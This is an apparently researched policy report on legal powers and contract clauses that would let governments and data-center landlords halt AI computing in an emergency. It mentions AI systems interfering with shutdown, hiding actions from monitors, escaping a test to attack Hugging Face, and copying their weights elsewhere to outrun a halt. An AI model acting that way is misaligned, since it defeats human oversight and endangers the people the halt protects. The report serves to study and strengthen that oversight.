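Incidents that allow an order include an AI interfering with a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of damage also counts. The incident must have already happened, so the Secretary could not act on a credible warning alone. Incidents during structured testing don't count, which could lead to disputes over cases like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face after escaping from an internal test.

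A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill had one cosponsor when Lieu introduced it, and Congress has not passed it.

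### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, already lets ministers make temporary regulations if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations can ban specified activities and confiscate property, with or without compensation. Ministers have to show that the need is urgent and that ordinary laws might not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case. No government has used these powers.

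Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* describes a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that concluded the government lacked the powers it needed to intervene in an AI crisis. That seems too strong if it was meant to cover powers under the 2004 Act, because ministers could probably use the Act to order data centers to shut down. But they would have to draft the regulations during the emergency and send them to landlords that had never practiced carrying out such an order.

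The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would create a more regular system. It would let a minister direct a regulated company to take necessary and proportionate steps to protect national security. Regulated companies would include colocation landlords above the 1-megawatt threshold. However, the law firm Gowling WLG notes that the bill's requirements focus on data-center operators' own networks and systems. A minister might therefore have trouble using a direction to make a landlord cut off a tenant whose AI was attacking someone else.

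Smaller sites could be harder to reach. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan says the rules for critical suppliers would partly cover small data centers that support essential services. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an August 2026 proposal by Baroness Kidron to cover a data center of any size if Ofcom thought an incident there could significantly affect the economy or daily life. A small building with 85 GPU servers might not be covered under either approach, because its ordinary business could be unimportant even if it was running a dangerous model.

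#### The proposed power to shut data centers

The Labour MP Alex Sobel, with 11 cosponsors from several parties, proposed an explicit shutdown power. His amendment, the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would allow regulations that let a minister shut down data centers, or AI systems that they use or deploy. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that important computer systems had been compromised, that an AI had helped cause this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk to human life, national security or essential services.

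The amendment would require data centers used for AI to have equipment for carrying out a shutdown and a secure channel for receiving orders, hold regular emergency exercises, and follow a review process before restarting. The minister would report to Parliament within seven days. Officials could turn off systems themselves if they reasonably believed that a company was about to disobey, and the company could then ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or order compensation.

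The definitions leave a gap for small clouds. An AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to companies that run essential services. That may have made sense for public chatbots, but an agent can be dangerous without having any users. One customer's private model on the example operator's servers might not meet the definition, even if it was attacking hospitals.

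Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords were also calling for an emergency power. Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment that included shutting down data centers.

#### The government's response

*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on September 4 that UK ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. A week later, the government had rejected the broader "kill switch" proposal, according to *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (Slashdot, 2026), which relays a BBC report. The government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere or someone abroad developed a similar one.

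This is a good argument against blocking British users from a foreign model. It is weaker against a power to shut down data centers in Britain, because stopping a model running there could interrupt an attack even if other copies exist. The attacker might restart the model in another country, but the delay could still be useful.

On October 19 the government proposed its own amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as finding out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats. Regulations would set out the details later, after consultation with industry. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) criticizes the amendment for giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspections could help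 officials decide whether a model is dangerous, but they would not give a landlord a legal reason to cut the power.

Some members of the House of Lords also wanted a stronger bill for other reasons. In November, a Lords committee found the bill's security standards inadequate, according to *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes on November 24, and the bill is due back in the Lords on December 7, so it is not yet law (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). The bill would also require data-center operators to report serious incidents within 24 hours, which could alert officials to an emergency but could still be too slow to stop one.

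### Powers in Singapore, the EU, Korea and Vietnam

Singapore's Cybersecurity Act gives the government one of the clearest existing powers to order an upstream firm to act. If there is a serious and imminent threat to essential services, national security or public safety, a minister can direct any person or organization to take measures against a threat to computers. This covers a landlord, even one that did not cause the problem. Officials could probably order a landlord to disconnect servers that were attacking others, but the power less clearly covers a dangerous model that had not yet threatened any computer. Singapore's 2026 data-center licensing law might make these orders easier to carry out if the regulator used license conditions to require shutdown plans.

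The EU, Korea and Vietnam have powers over AI systems, but they address them mainly to the companies that make or use AI.

| Law | Who can act | Trigger | Main limit for upstream enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | National authorities, or the European Commission for general-purpose models | Usually a breach of the law or a finding of risk | Orders go to AI providers and users, not to landlords or lenders |
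| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | It covers developers, providers and users, who may refuse for good cause |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | The responsible government agencies | A serious incident | It provides for suspending AI systems, not for cutting power to buildings |

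The EU process can also be slow. A national authority can give a company up to 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall an unlawful high-risk system. The Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But this would do little to stop the use of an open model that thousands of people had already copied.

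Korea's law has the most suitable trigger of the three, because officials can act before anyone gets hurt. A neocloud might count as a provider or user, but a landlord probably would not. Perez doubts the law would work in an emergency, because so many agencies share the power and none has a dedicated system for using it.

### Perez's proposed emergency power

Perez proposes a law that would let the agency overseeing an AI system directly order infrastructure companies to interrupt particular AI activity to prevent serious and imminent harm. These companies might include computing providers, model hosts, and operators of the gateways that connect agents to their tools. They would have a duty to maintain the ability to stop such activity, and everyone whose cooperation was necessary would agree on a plan before the system went into use.

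Each order would have to:

- identify the activity and limit disruption to other users
- give reasons
- expire after a short period unless the agency showed that it was still necessary
- explain what must happen before service resumes and who decides whether it has happened

The company would also get a prompt review. This is more careful than the AI Kill Switch Act, which sets no time limit and no rule for when a system can restart. Perez would have companies check that an order is genuine, since a fake order could be an effective way to attack a data center.

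The proposal would need changes to work for small clouds. Computing providers would include neoclouds, but Perez does not clearly include landlords. A landlord also could not identify a particular AI activity, so an order to the example operator's landlord would have to list racks or circuits. An agency that did not know which racks were involved would have to either stop the whole cluster or wait for better information.

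Plans agreed before a system goes into use would also miss many open models. A customer can rent a server and start running an open model within minutes, so nobody would ask the landlord to join a plan for that model. Requiring one plan for each building, covering any AI that might run there, would be more practical.

Lenders and lessors can contribute less once a landlord is under a binding order. The government could direct them not to interfere or treat the halt as a default, but it would not need them to remove any equipment. It might need their help to keep seized or surrendered GPUs switched off after the landlord's role ended.

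### Hearings and compensation

American law normally gives a company notice and a hearing before the government stops it from using its property. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterward. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close surface mines immediately if they endangered the public. Mine owners could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. A law for AI halts could use a similar rule, though a three-day halt would end before an operator got an answer that took five days.

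The government would probably not owe compensation for a short halt. In October 1942 a wartime agency ordered most gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could produce more useful metals. The Supreme Court decided in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had not taken possession of the mines. By the same reasoning, the government would not have to pay for ordering a landlord to turn off GPUs, but it probably would if it took the GPUs and used them itself.

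Compensating operators might still be sensible. Covering three days of lost sales for 200 operators like the one in the example would cost about $78 million. Companies that expected payment would have less reason to hide their clusters or rush to court. The cost could also discourage officials from ordering a halt on weak evidence. But full payment to an operator that had ignored warnings about a dangerous customer would reward carelessness, so a law could reduce payments to companies at fault.

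Another problem with ordering a landlord to halt a tenant is that the landlord receives the order but the tenant loses most of the money. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids this by dealing only with AI companies. If only the landlord could appeal, it might not bother, especially if the order protected it from lawsuits. The tenant would need its own right to see the reasons for the order and challenge them, and its lender might want the same right if the halt was likely to last for months.

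## Stopping many operators at once, across borders

A landlord with a binding order could probably stop the example operator in an afternoon. Stopping it without an order, or through a lender or vendor, could take days or weeks, and the GPUs might never stop. To stop 200 operators, officials would also have to find the machines before they could order anyone to switch them off.

### Four ways to stop one operator

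Perez found no AI law now in force that lets officials order a landlord to cut a tenant's power. Suppose one did, and the order arrived on a weekday, when the landlord has technicians on site. All times are estimates.

| Time after the order arrives | What the landlord and operator have done |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | The landlord has called the agency back on a known number to check that the order is genuine |
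| 1½ hours | A lawyer has read the order, and staff have matched the operator's 64 racks to their circuits |
| 2½ hours | The operator has saved its work and shut down its servers remotely |
| 3½ hours | Two technicians have opened all 128 breakers |
| 4 hours | Staff have locked the breakers, canceled the operator's door passes and checked that the racks draw no power |

At night, or at a site where technicians are only on call, this could take several hours longer. Unsuitable equipment can also cause delays. In March 2021 a fire destroyed the French cloud company OVHcloud's data center in Strasbourg. The electricity supplier's team arrived at 1:20 a.m. but did not disconnect the site until 3:28, according to a fire-service report quoted on the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network engineers. The site had no general cut-off switch, and the backup power equipment was still live afterward.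 TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?* reports that firefighters met electric arcs more than a meter long outside the power room. Opening breakers should be easier when there is no fire.

The other three routes are slower.

| Time since the start | Landlord with a public order | Landlord relying on its contract | Lender, after a missed payment | Vendor ending a license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
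| 4 hours | All 2,048 GPUs are off | Lawyers are looking for a ground to act | All GPUs are running | The operator has received a notice |
| 2 days | Off | Off if there is good evidence of hacking, otherwise running | Running | Running, unless the operator obeys |
| 10 days | Off | A judge may have ordered the power back on | Running | A court may have heard the vendor's first request |
| 35 days | Off, if the order is still in force | Depends on the court | The lender may unplug its 1,024 GPUs | Depends on the court |

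A landlord relying on its contract may never find a ground for suspension if the operator has done nothing wrong.

The lender's 35 days consist of 30 for the borrower to add cash, three for the lender to decide and two for a crew to reach the building. This assumes that the landlord has already agreed to let the crew in. The lessor's 1,024 GPUs would still keep running, and a bankruptcy filing could block the seizure.

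### From one operator to 200

Two hundred operators like the example would have 51,200 servers on 25,600 breakers and draw about 600 megawatts. Opening the breakers would take little longer than for one operator, because the landlords could all work at once. The main exception would be where a landlord had many of the operators in one building and only one crew, which would have to open their breakers in turn.

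The bottleneck would probably be the government office that sends the orders. Suppose an official needs three hours to find out where an operator keeps its servers, who the landlord is and which racks to list. Ten officials working around the clock would need 60 hours to prepare 200 orders. They could send about 67 in the first 20 hours, which would give landlords at least four hours to carry out each of those orders before the first day ended. With an accurate register of these details, an official might need only 15 minutes per operator, and all 200 orders could go out within five hours.

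The delay matters because a model could easily be copied to another cloud while officials were still working through a list. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models at around 1 terabyte. Copying that much data at 10 gigabits per second would take about 13 minutes. Landlords could reduce the risk by disconnecting customers' network links as soon as an order arrived, before switching off the breakers. If an operator manages its servers through a separate cable, the landlord could leave that cable connected so that the operator could still shut the servers down remotely.

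The other routes would also get harder, with up to 200 lenders to persuade or 200 license cases to bring to court.

### Finding the GPUs and the people who control them

Tenants in a shared hall often keep their racks in locked cages. The landlord knows who pays for each cage but may not know what is inside. Power use is a good clue, since the example operator's racks draw about 47 kilowatts each, several times as much as a typical rack of business servers. But a university's supercomputer could draw a similar amount, so officials would still need to ask what is inside.

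Small clusters are harder to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests that governments could find large data centers in days or weeks. It rates sites with 10,000 chips as probably fairly easy to find, those with 1,000 as unclear and those with fewer than 100 as potentially quite difficult. The example operator is near the unclear category. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centers from others. Even a search that took days would be too slow in an emergency, so governments would have to find the sites in advance.

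King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes a US Senate bill, proposed by Mark Warner, that would require data centers with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts to report their electricity use and backup generation each year. Federal agencies would publish the reports. The example operator's 3 megawatts would fall well below the threshold, although the building it shares might meet it. The reports wouldn't have to name tenants, and the law firm thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

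Subleases can hide the operator from its landlord. Where Verizon resells Equinix space, for instance, Equinix's direct customer may be Verizon rather than the company whose servers fill the racks. The operator's customers can also resell its servers. Suppose the example operator rents its space from a reseller, then rents 40 servers for a year to a startup that sells time on them by the hour. The landlord knows only the reseller, and the operator knows the startup but not the customers using the GPUs.

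If an order named the startup, the landlord would not know which servers to stop. Officials would have to contact the reseller and then the operator to learn which racks held the 40 servers. If either was slow to answer, officials would have to choose between waiting and stopping all 256.

### Sparing hospitals in the same hall

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to shut down AI chips in an emergency. A data center can disconnect the whole building from its main and backup power, or it can unplug only the AI chips. They warn that the first method would harm outsiders if the building also housed important computers that don't run AI, so they recommend keeping those computers apart from the AI chips.

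Few sites follow that advice. The draft treaty also asks countries to separate AI chips from most other chips, but according to its commentary, data centers often mix them today, and separating them could be more trouble than monitoring mixed sites. A shutdown can spread across a site. When the Strasbourg fire destroyed one data center and seriously damaged another, OVHcloud closed all four on the site that day, according to Data Center Dynamics.

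Suppose a hospital keeps its patient records in the same hall as the example operator. A landlord that opened the operator's 128 breakers one by one could leave the hospital's racks running, but one mislabeled circuit could take the records offline. The landlord could reduce that risk by having the operator shut its servers down first. Technicians could then check which circuits had stopped drawing power against the list of the operator's circuits before opening any breakers.

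A hospital that rents the operator's GPUs, perhaps to read medical scans, is a harder case because the landlord can't see that customer. Only the operator could tell officials which servers the hospital used, and it would need to do so before the power went off. Operators would also have a reason to exaggerate how many of their customers were essential.

### Saving evidence and checking that the machines are off

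Cutting the power to a running server erases its memory, which might hold the only record of what an AI agent was doing. Files on disk usually survive. Investigators would want both the memory and the files to find out which other systems the AI had reached and when the operator could safely restart.

An orderly shutdown could preserve most of this evidence. After the landlord disconnected the customers' network links, the operator would copy the memory of the suspect servers to disk and shut everything down. Each server has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, which would take just over five minutes to save at 2 gigabytes per second. The landlord would then cut the power at the breakers and keep the disks locked in place until investigators arrived.

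Warning the operator first requires some trust in it. If the AI has taken over the operator's systems, or the operator is helping the AI, a warning gives them both time to delete the evidence. Officials who suspect either should have the landlord cut the power immediately and accept the loss of whatever was in memory.

After a shutdown, somebody has to check that the machines stay off. Scher and Thiergart suggest measuring a site's power use, accounting for any on-site generation, or possibly using thermal imaging. If only some of the chips are off, they suggest cameras or inspections. They note that when a building has both AI and other chips, it is hard to infer from total power use how many are running. In a shared building that normally draws 10 megawatts, 13 hidden GPU servers would use about 150 kilowatts. That is 1.5% of the total and could easily pass for normal variation. A landlord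 that meters each rack could check much more precisely.

If 20 inspectors each visited two sites a day, they would need five days to check 200 operators, so a three-day halt would end before they finished. The checks would be more demanding between countries that distrust each other. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, rival states could let each other's inspectors confirm that AI chips had no power.

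### The Russian aircraft leases

The closest real test of owners enforcing a legal order on many customers at once came in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24. Two days later, an EU ban on supplying aircraft to Russia took effect, though existing leases could continue until March 28. Britain imposed a similar ban on March 1 with no grace period. Western lessors had 515 aircraft with Russian airlines, according to *Lessors make limited headway with Russian aircraft returns* (Clark, 2022).

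*Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), a judgment of the High Court in London, gives a day-by-day account. AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, reacted quickly. On February 26 it asked more than a dozen airlines to fly its aircraft to France, Spain or Ireland, and over the next two weeks it ended one lease after another.

Whether AerCap got an aircraft back depended mostly on where the aircraft was and who would help. AerCap held one in Turkey but failed to stop two others from leaving the Dominican Republic. One of them returned to Russia and then flew to Egypt a few days later, and AerCap eventually recovered it.

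Meanwhile the Russian government made it harder for airlines to cooperate:

- On February 27, news outlets reported a warning from prosecutors that helping foreign organizations act against Russia's security could be treason, with up to 20 years in prison.
- On March 5, the aviation agency advised airlines to stop flying foreign-registered leased aircraft abroad, where lessors might seize them.
- On March 10, a ban on exporting aircraft took effect.
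- On March 14, a new law let the agency certify foreign-leased aircraft as safe to fly.
- From March 23, airlines could put the aircraft on the Russian register without the lessor's consent.

The lessors therefore had 12 days between the start of the EU ban and the start of the Russian one. "The aircraft are staying here," the transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, told a parliamentary committee on March 22.

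By the EU's deadline, all the members of Ireland's aircraft-leasing association had ended their Russian leases. But Clark reports that only 79 of the 515 aircraft, or 15%, were back with their lessors or had been outside Russia when the war began. Another 261 had flown within Russia in the previous week. IBA, an aviation consultancy, counted 32 that had left Russian operators since the invasion. Savelyev later gave totals of 595 aircraft demanded and 75 lost, but by those figures too, Russia kept most of the fleet.

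The number of aircraft that Russia re-registered is less certain. On March 22, Savelyev put it at almost 800. A week later, Clark found that 139 aircraft had moved to the Russian register from Ireland and Bermuda, including 35 that belonged to Western lessors. Savelyev may have been counting transfers still in progress.

The lessors then tried to recover their losses from insurers. The London case covered 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, insured for more than $4.5 billion according to the court's summary, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025). The insurers disagreed about whether the airlines had kept the aircraft for commercial reasons or because the Russian government had forced them to. In June 2025, Mr Justice Butcher ruled that the lessors had lost the aircraft on March 10, 2022, because of the export ban, so the insurers that covered war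 risks had to pay.

AerCap won just over $1 billion of the roughly $2 billion it wanted, according to Claims Journal's *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling on Jets Lost* (2026). It had already received about $1.3 billion through settlements with some of the airlines and a Russian insurer. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal let war-risk insurers challenge the ruling, including the finding that the aircraft were a total loss (7KBW). A trial over the airlines' own insurance was due to begin in the fall of 2026, more than four years after the leases ended.

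### Where chips differ from aircraft

The aircraft lessors in the Russian case had the right to their planes but no way to stop them from flying. A hardware lessor or GPU lender would have much the same problem, since the chips sit in someone else's building. A landlord controls the power supply, so it can stop a cluster without removing the chips. If the landlord is in the country that issues the order, it could do this in hours, and the Russian case is a poor guide to what would happen.

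The Russian case is much more relevant to a cluster in a country that wants the computers to keep running. That country could forbid its landlords to cut the power, just as Russia forbade its airlines to return aircraft. Chips would be even harder to recover than aircraft, because some of the aircraft were abroad when the lessors acted, whereas servers don't leave the data center in normal use.

Foreign lenders might not help either. 9fin reported that the lenders for the planned Indonesian GPU loan would mainly be Asia-Pacific banks, which might have little reason to follow an American request. Ansari also points out that if one country halts its clouds, customers could move to clouds in another country with weaker rules.

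Cutting off support for aircraft has worked slowly, and withholding software updates and replacement GPUs from a foreign neocloud would probably take years to have much effect too. In its June 2022 aviation plan, Russia expected at least 70% of its foreign aircraft to remain in use until the end of 2025, despite Western bans on spare parts. McGuireWoods, a law firm that represented one of the lessors, wrote after the 2025 ruling that nearly all the aircraft in dispute were still flying inside Russia.

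### A combined estimate

The share of operators that upstream firms could stop within a day is roughly

reach × right × means × compliance within 24 hours.

Each factor is a share of the operators left after the previous one. If landlords can be reached for 70% of operators, "right" is the share of that 70% whose landlords have the legal right to act. The inputs below are invented, and the last column applies the result to 200 operators in one country.

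| Route | Reach | Right | Means | Compliance within 24 hours | Share stopped | Operators stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords with a public order but no register | 70% | 95% | 85% | 33% | 19% | 37 |
| Landlords with a public order, a register and regular drills | 90% | 95% | 95% | 90% | 73% | 146 |
| Landlords relying on contracts | 70% | 10% | 85% | 30% | 2% | 4 |
| Lenders declaring default | 40% | 2% | 30% | 10% | 0.02% | 0 |
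| Vendor ending licenses | 95% | 90% | 5% | 50% | 2% | 4 |

The 33% in the first row comes from the 67 orders that officials could send early enough without a register. If compliance alone rose to 90%, landlords would stop 102 operators instead of 37, so most of the benefit of preparation comes from sending orders faster. The lender route fails mainly because few operators are in default on any given day, so lenders rarely have the right to act. The vendor route fails because vendors lack the means to stop operators.

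These numbers would be lower still if some countries did not take part. If only 60% of the 200 operators were in participating countries, even the well-prepared landlords would stop about 88, or 44% of all 200.

How much that would help depends on what the AI is doing. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or more GPUs to train but only a few to run. Suppose a training run needs all of five operators the size of the example, and each has an independent 44% chance of being in the part that stops. The run would continue only if the halt missed all five, which would happen about 6% of the time. If each of the five instead had its own copy of a finished model, at least one copy would keep running about 98% of the time.

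## Contract terms for an emergency halt

Even a well-prepared landlord needs a legal right to act, and most current contracts don't give it one when the tenant has done nothing wrong. An emergency suspension clause would fill that gap by letting an upstream firm stop service during a declared AI emergency, even if nobody has defaulted. None of the contracts described so far contains such a clause, but shipping companies and electric utilities already use similar terms.

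### Models from shipping and electricity

The most useful model is the *Sanctions Clause for Time Charter Parties 2020* (2019) from BIMCO, a shipping trade association. A time charter is a contract to hire a ship and its crew for a fixed period. If a voyage becomes subject to sanctions after it has begun, the ship's owner may refuse to continue. If the customer gives no new orders within 48 hours, the owner may unload the cargo at any safe port. An owner that follows these steps does not breach the contract. The customer must keep paying for the ship, cover claims from cargo owners, and include the same clause in its own contract if it rents the ship to someone else.

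BIMCO's 2010 version let owners refuse orders that "in their reasonable judgment" would expose them to sanctions, according to Reed Smith's *Managing sanctions risk in 2020* (2020). To avoid disputes, BIMCO made the new version depend instead on whether an authority, such as the United Nations or the United States, has imposed sanctions. The new version also lets a party end the contract if the other party is on a sanctions list, but BIMCO prefers new orders or a suspension when the problem is the voyage, according to Maritime Professional's *BIMCO's Sanctions Clauses to Meet Challenges*.

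White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes a July 2026 order from Texas's utility commission about a planned 260-megawatt AI data center that will share a grid connection with a wind farm. In a grid emergency, the data center must disconnect within 30 minutes of an instruction, without compensation. The grid operator must give 60 minutes' warning "when practicable". Crusoe, which proposed the project, argued that shutting down that quickly could damage servers and lose data. The commission treated this as a risk the company had accepted in exchange for a faster connection. The conditions also bind future owners, which would matter for neoclouds that move their chips between special-purpose companies.

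### The parts of the clause

The *trigger* should be a certificate from a named outside body. A landlord that judged the emergency itself could be wrong, as Whinstone was about Rhodium's debt. Perez notes that a June 2026 executive order gives AI security tasks to five US officials without putting one in charge, so a clause that mentioned only "the government" would leave landlords unsure whose warning counted. The body would also have to agree to the role, because a private contract can't make an agency issue certificates.

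The *scope* of a halt should list racks or circuits, or cover all of the tenant's AI servers, because a landlord can't see workloads. If the scope is vague, the landlord may cut off too much or wait for details that nobody can provide. When officials want to stop only one workload, the operator should have a chance to stop it and prove that it did.

If the clause doesn't set its own *notice* period, the parties could argue over whether the contract's usual 30 days apply. A construction contract in Law Insider's *Common use of Owner-Directed Suspension Clause in Contracts* requires five business days' notice before a suspension, but none in an emergency. An AI clause could require one hour's notice and let the certifying body waive it if a warning might reach the AI.

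An emergency halt should cut customers' network links first, then shut down the servers, then switch off power at the breakers. Any other order could destroy evidence or give a model time to copy itself elsewhere. Perez found only one American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require companies to preserve the model and its operating records during a halt.

Payments need their own rule, because a general clause excusing companies from events beyond their control may not cover them. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, advises asking which obligation the event prevented. A tenant can still pay rent during a halt, even though the landlord can't supply power. Under DTE Electric's *Primary Supply Agreement* (2025), a contract to power a Michigan data center, the customer owes a minimum charge that falls if the utility can't supply enough power. In an AI halt the utility could still supply it,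 so the customer might owe the full minimum for electricity it wasn't allowed to use.

A *release from liability* would remove much of the landlord's reason to refuse to cut the power. In the earlier comparison, cutting the power was cheaper than refusing if the landlord had immunity and was reimbursed for the outage credit. A release that also canceled the credit would have the same effect without public money. FTI Consulting's *A New Contracting Model for AI Data Centres* points out that such credits are meant to cover small interruptions, not lost revenue, so landlords can't rely on them to settle a claim over a long halt.

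*Lenders and guarantors* have to consent to the halt clause, because a contract between landlord and tenant can't change the terms of a loan. Without the lender's consent, a landlord that obeys the clause might cause a default on the loan. Quinn Emanuel warns that defaults in data-center financing could spread through linked contracts. A guarantor that hasn't agreed to the change may also be able to escape its guarantee. The waivers that lenders already ask landlords to sign could record the lender's consent to a halt.

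The contract should require the operator to impose the same duties on its subtenants and customers. Otherwise, a customer could sue the operator over a stop that the landlord was entitled to make, or a reseller could refuse to identify its users. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) already advises data-center companies to consider how the risk of power cuts affects their agreements with end customers. Barnett and colleagues recommend strong identity checks at cloud providers, which would help officials trace a rogue AI.

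*Restart conditions* prevent a halt from lasting indefinitely or ending too early. Perez found no AI law in force that specifies who may authorize a restart or what evidence they need. An expiry date also helps prevent an indefinite halt. In January 2026, the US Energy Department let PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, direct data centers to run their backup generators as a last resort. That order expired after five days, according to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026).

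Finally, regular drills would reveal mislabeled circuits and outdated phone numbers. PJM sent its instructions to large customers partly through the companies that own the power lines, according to PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure*. A message that passes through several companies can easily be held up if nobody has practiced sending it.

### An illustrative clause

This draft would go into the contract between the landlord and the operator. The lender, lessor and any guarantor would sign it too.

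1. A halt begins when the Agency certifies that AI computing poses a serious and immediate danger to the public and the Landlord confirms the certificate with the Agency's listed contact.
2. The Landlord shall stop only the equipment that the certificate covers. If the certificate names a workload, the Operator may avoid a wider stop by proving within two hours that the workload has ended.
3. The Landlord shall give one hour's notice unless the certificate forbids it. It shall disconnect customer networks, let the Operator save its records and shut down, and then cut the power.
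4. Rent for space, interest and half of all equipment rent remain payable. Power charges stop. Loan principal and the other half of equipment rent move to the end of their terms.
5. No effect of the halt is a default under any signatory's contract with the Operator. Financial tests shall leave out the halted days.
6. A signatory that follows this clause in good faith has performed its contract and owes no damages or credits. The Operator shall cover its customers' claims against the others.
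7. The Operator shall include matching terms in every sublease and customer contract.
8. The halt ends after 72 hours unless the Agency renews it, with written reasons, for up to seven days at a time. The Agency shall publish restart conditions and may end the halt early once it certifies that the Operator has met them.
9. During a halt, nobody may use the Operator's space, power or equipment for other AI work.
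10. The signatories shall hold a drill twice a year, including a real shutdown of one rack.

### A 20-day halt at the example operator

Suppose the Agency certifies an emergency covering all AI computing in the country. The landlord follows the clause, and all 2,048 GPUs are off about four hours later. The Agency renews the halt three times, then ends it on day 20.

The special-purpose company that borrowed $30 million loses $1.3 million in revenue. Its loan has the same 1.35 income test as CoreWeave's. One monthly loan payment, including $300,000 of interest, falls due during the halt. Its power is assumed to cost $75,000 in a normal month.

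| In the month of the halt | Lender has not signed the clause | Lender has signed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $650,000 | $650,000 |
| Running costs | $600,000 | $550,000 |
| Loan payment due | $790,000 | $300,000 |
| Shortfall | $740,000 | $200,000 |
| Three-month income as a multiple of debt payments | 1.16 | 1.7, leaving out the halted days |

A reserve like the one in CoreWeave's loan would hold about $1.4 million, enough to cover either shortfall. A lender that hadn't signed could therefore receive every payment on time and still declare a default, because 1.16 is below the 1.35 minimum. The owners would need to add about $450,000 to prevent it. If they couldn't, the landlord's compliance with its own contract could lead the lender to seize 128 servers and rent them to someone else.

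Sanctions have caused similar conflicts. The law firm Bracewell (2024) describes loans in which sanctions on a lender entitle it to immediate repayment but also forbid the borrower to pay. The draft avoids such a conflict by having the lender agree in advance that the halt is not a default.

Even with the clause, the operator loses $2.6 million in sales across both halves of the cluster and has to pay the lessor half the rent while earning nothing, so a weak company could still fail.

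### How similar clauses became standard

Sanctions clauses spread through lending because lenders themselves faced penalties. Mondaq's *Sanctions confirmations in facility agreements* describes lenders in 2014 asking borrowers for various promises, with no standard wording. The law firm Carson McDowell (2026) says these clauses have become routine in British loans, and warns that very broad ones can make a loan hard to use.

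Trade bodies help by supplying templates. The Loan Market Association (LMA), which publishes model contracts for lenders, has standard wording for cases where a loan becomes illegal for one of its lenders. That lender's commitment ends and the borrower repays that lender (Mayer Brown, 2022). Meloni writes in *The Role of the Lawyer* that the wide use of LMA terms has reduced how much of each contract lawyers have to work out from scratch.

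A new template can take a long time, though. Clifford Chance's *Majority Voting for Payment Term Amendments in Sovereign Loans* (2022) reports that one new clause for loans to governments took 18 months to two years to develop, even with the UK Treasury leading the work and the International Monetary Fund taking part. At that pace, an AI clause begun at the end of 2026 would be ready in the second half of 2028.

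Banks have moved faster under pressure from regulators. After the 2008 financial crisis, officials worried that a failing bank's trading partners would all end their contracts at once. In October 2014, 18 large banks agreed to pause some of their rights to end contracts if one of them entered an official rescue process. According to ISDA (2014), the derivatives trade association, the agreement applied to existing as well as new contracts and covered more than 90% of the banks' outstanding derivatives by face value. A 2015 version added other kinds of financial contracts (ISDA (2015)).

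Regulators had promised rules to bring in more firms, and the Federal Reserve adopted its rule in 2017 (*Restrictions on Qualified Financial Contracts of Systemically Important US Banking Organizations*, Federal Register, 2017). According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, banks could amend their contracts one by one or sign a shared agreement that changed many at once. This is the best precedent for getting lenders to consent to an AI halt. However, regulators already supervised those 18 banks closely, while some of the many lenders to small neoclouds may be outside banking regulation.

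Power-cut terms, by contrast, spread because some data centers will accept interruptions in order to connect to the grid sooner. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* describes a service that lets data centers connect before grid upgrades are finished if they accept interruptible power. The Texas law on cutting off large power users also makes shutoff equipment a condition of connection, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

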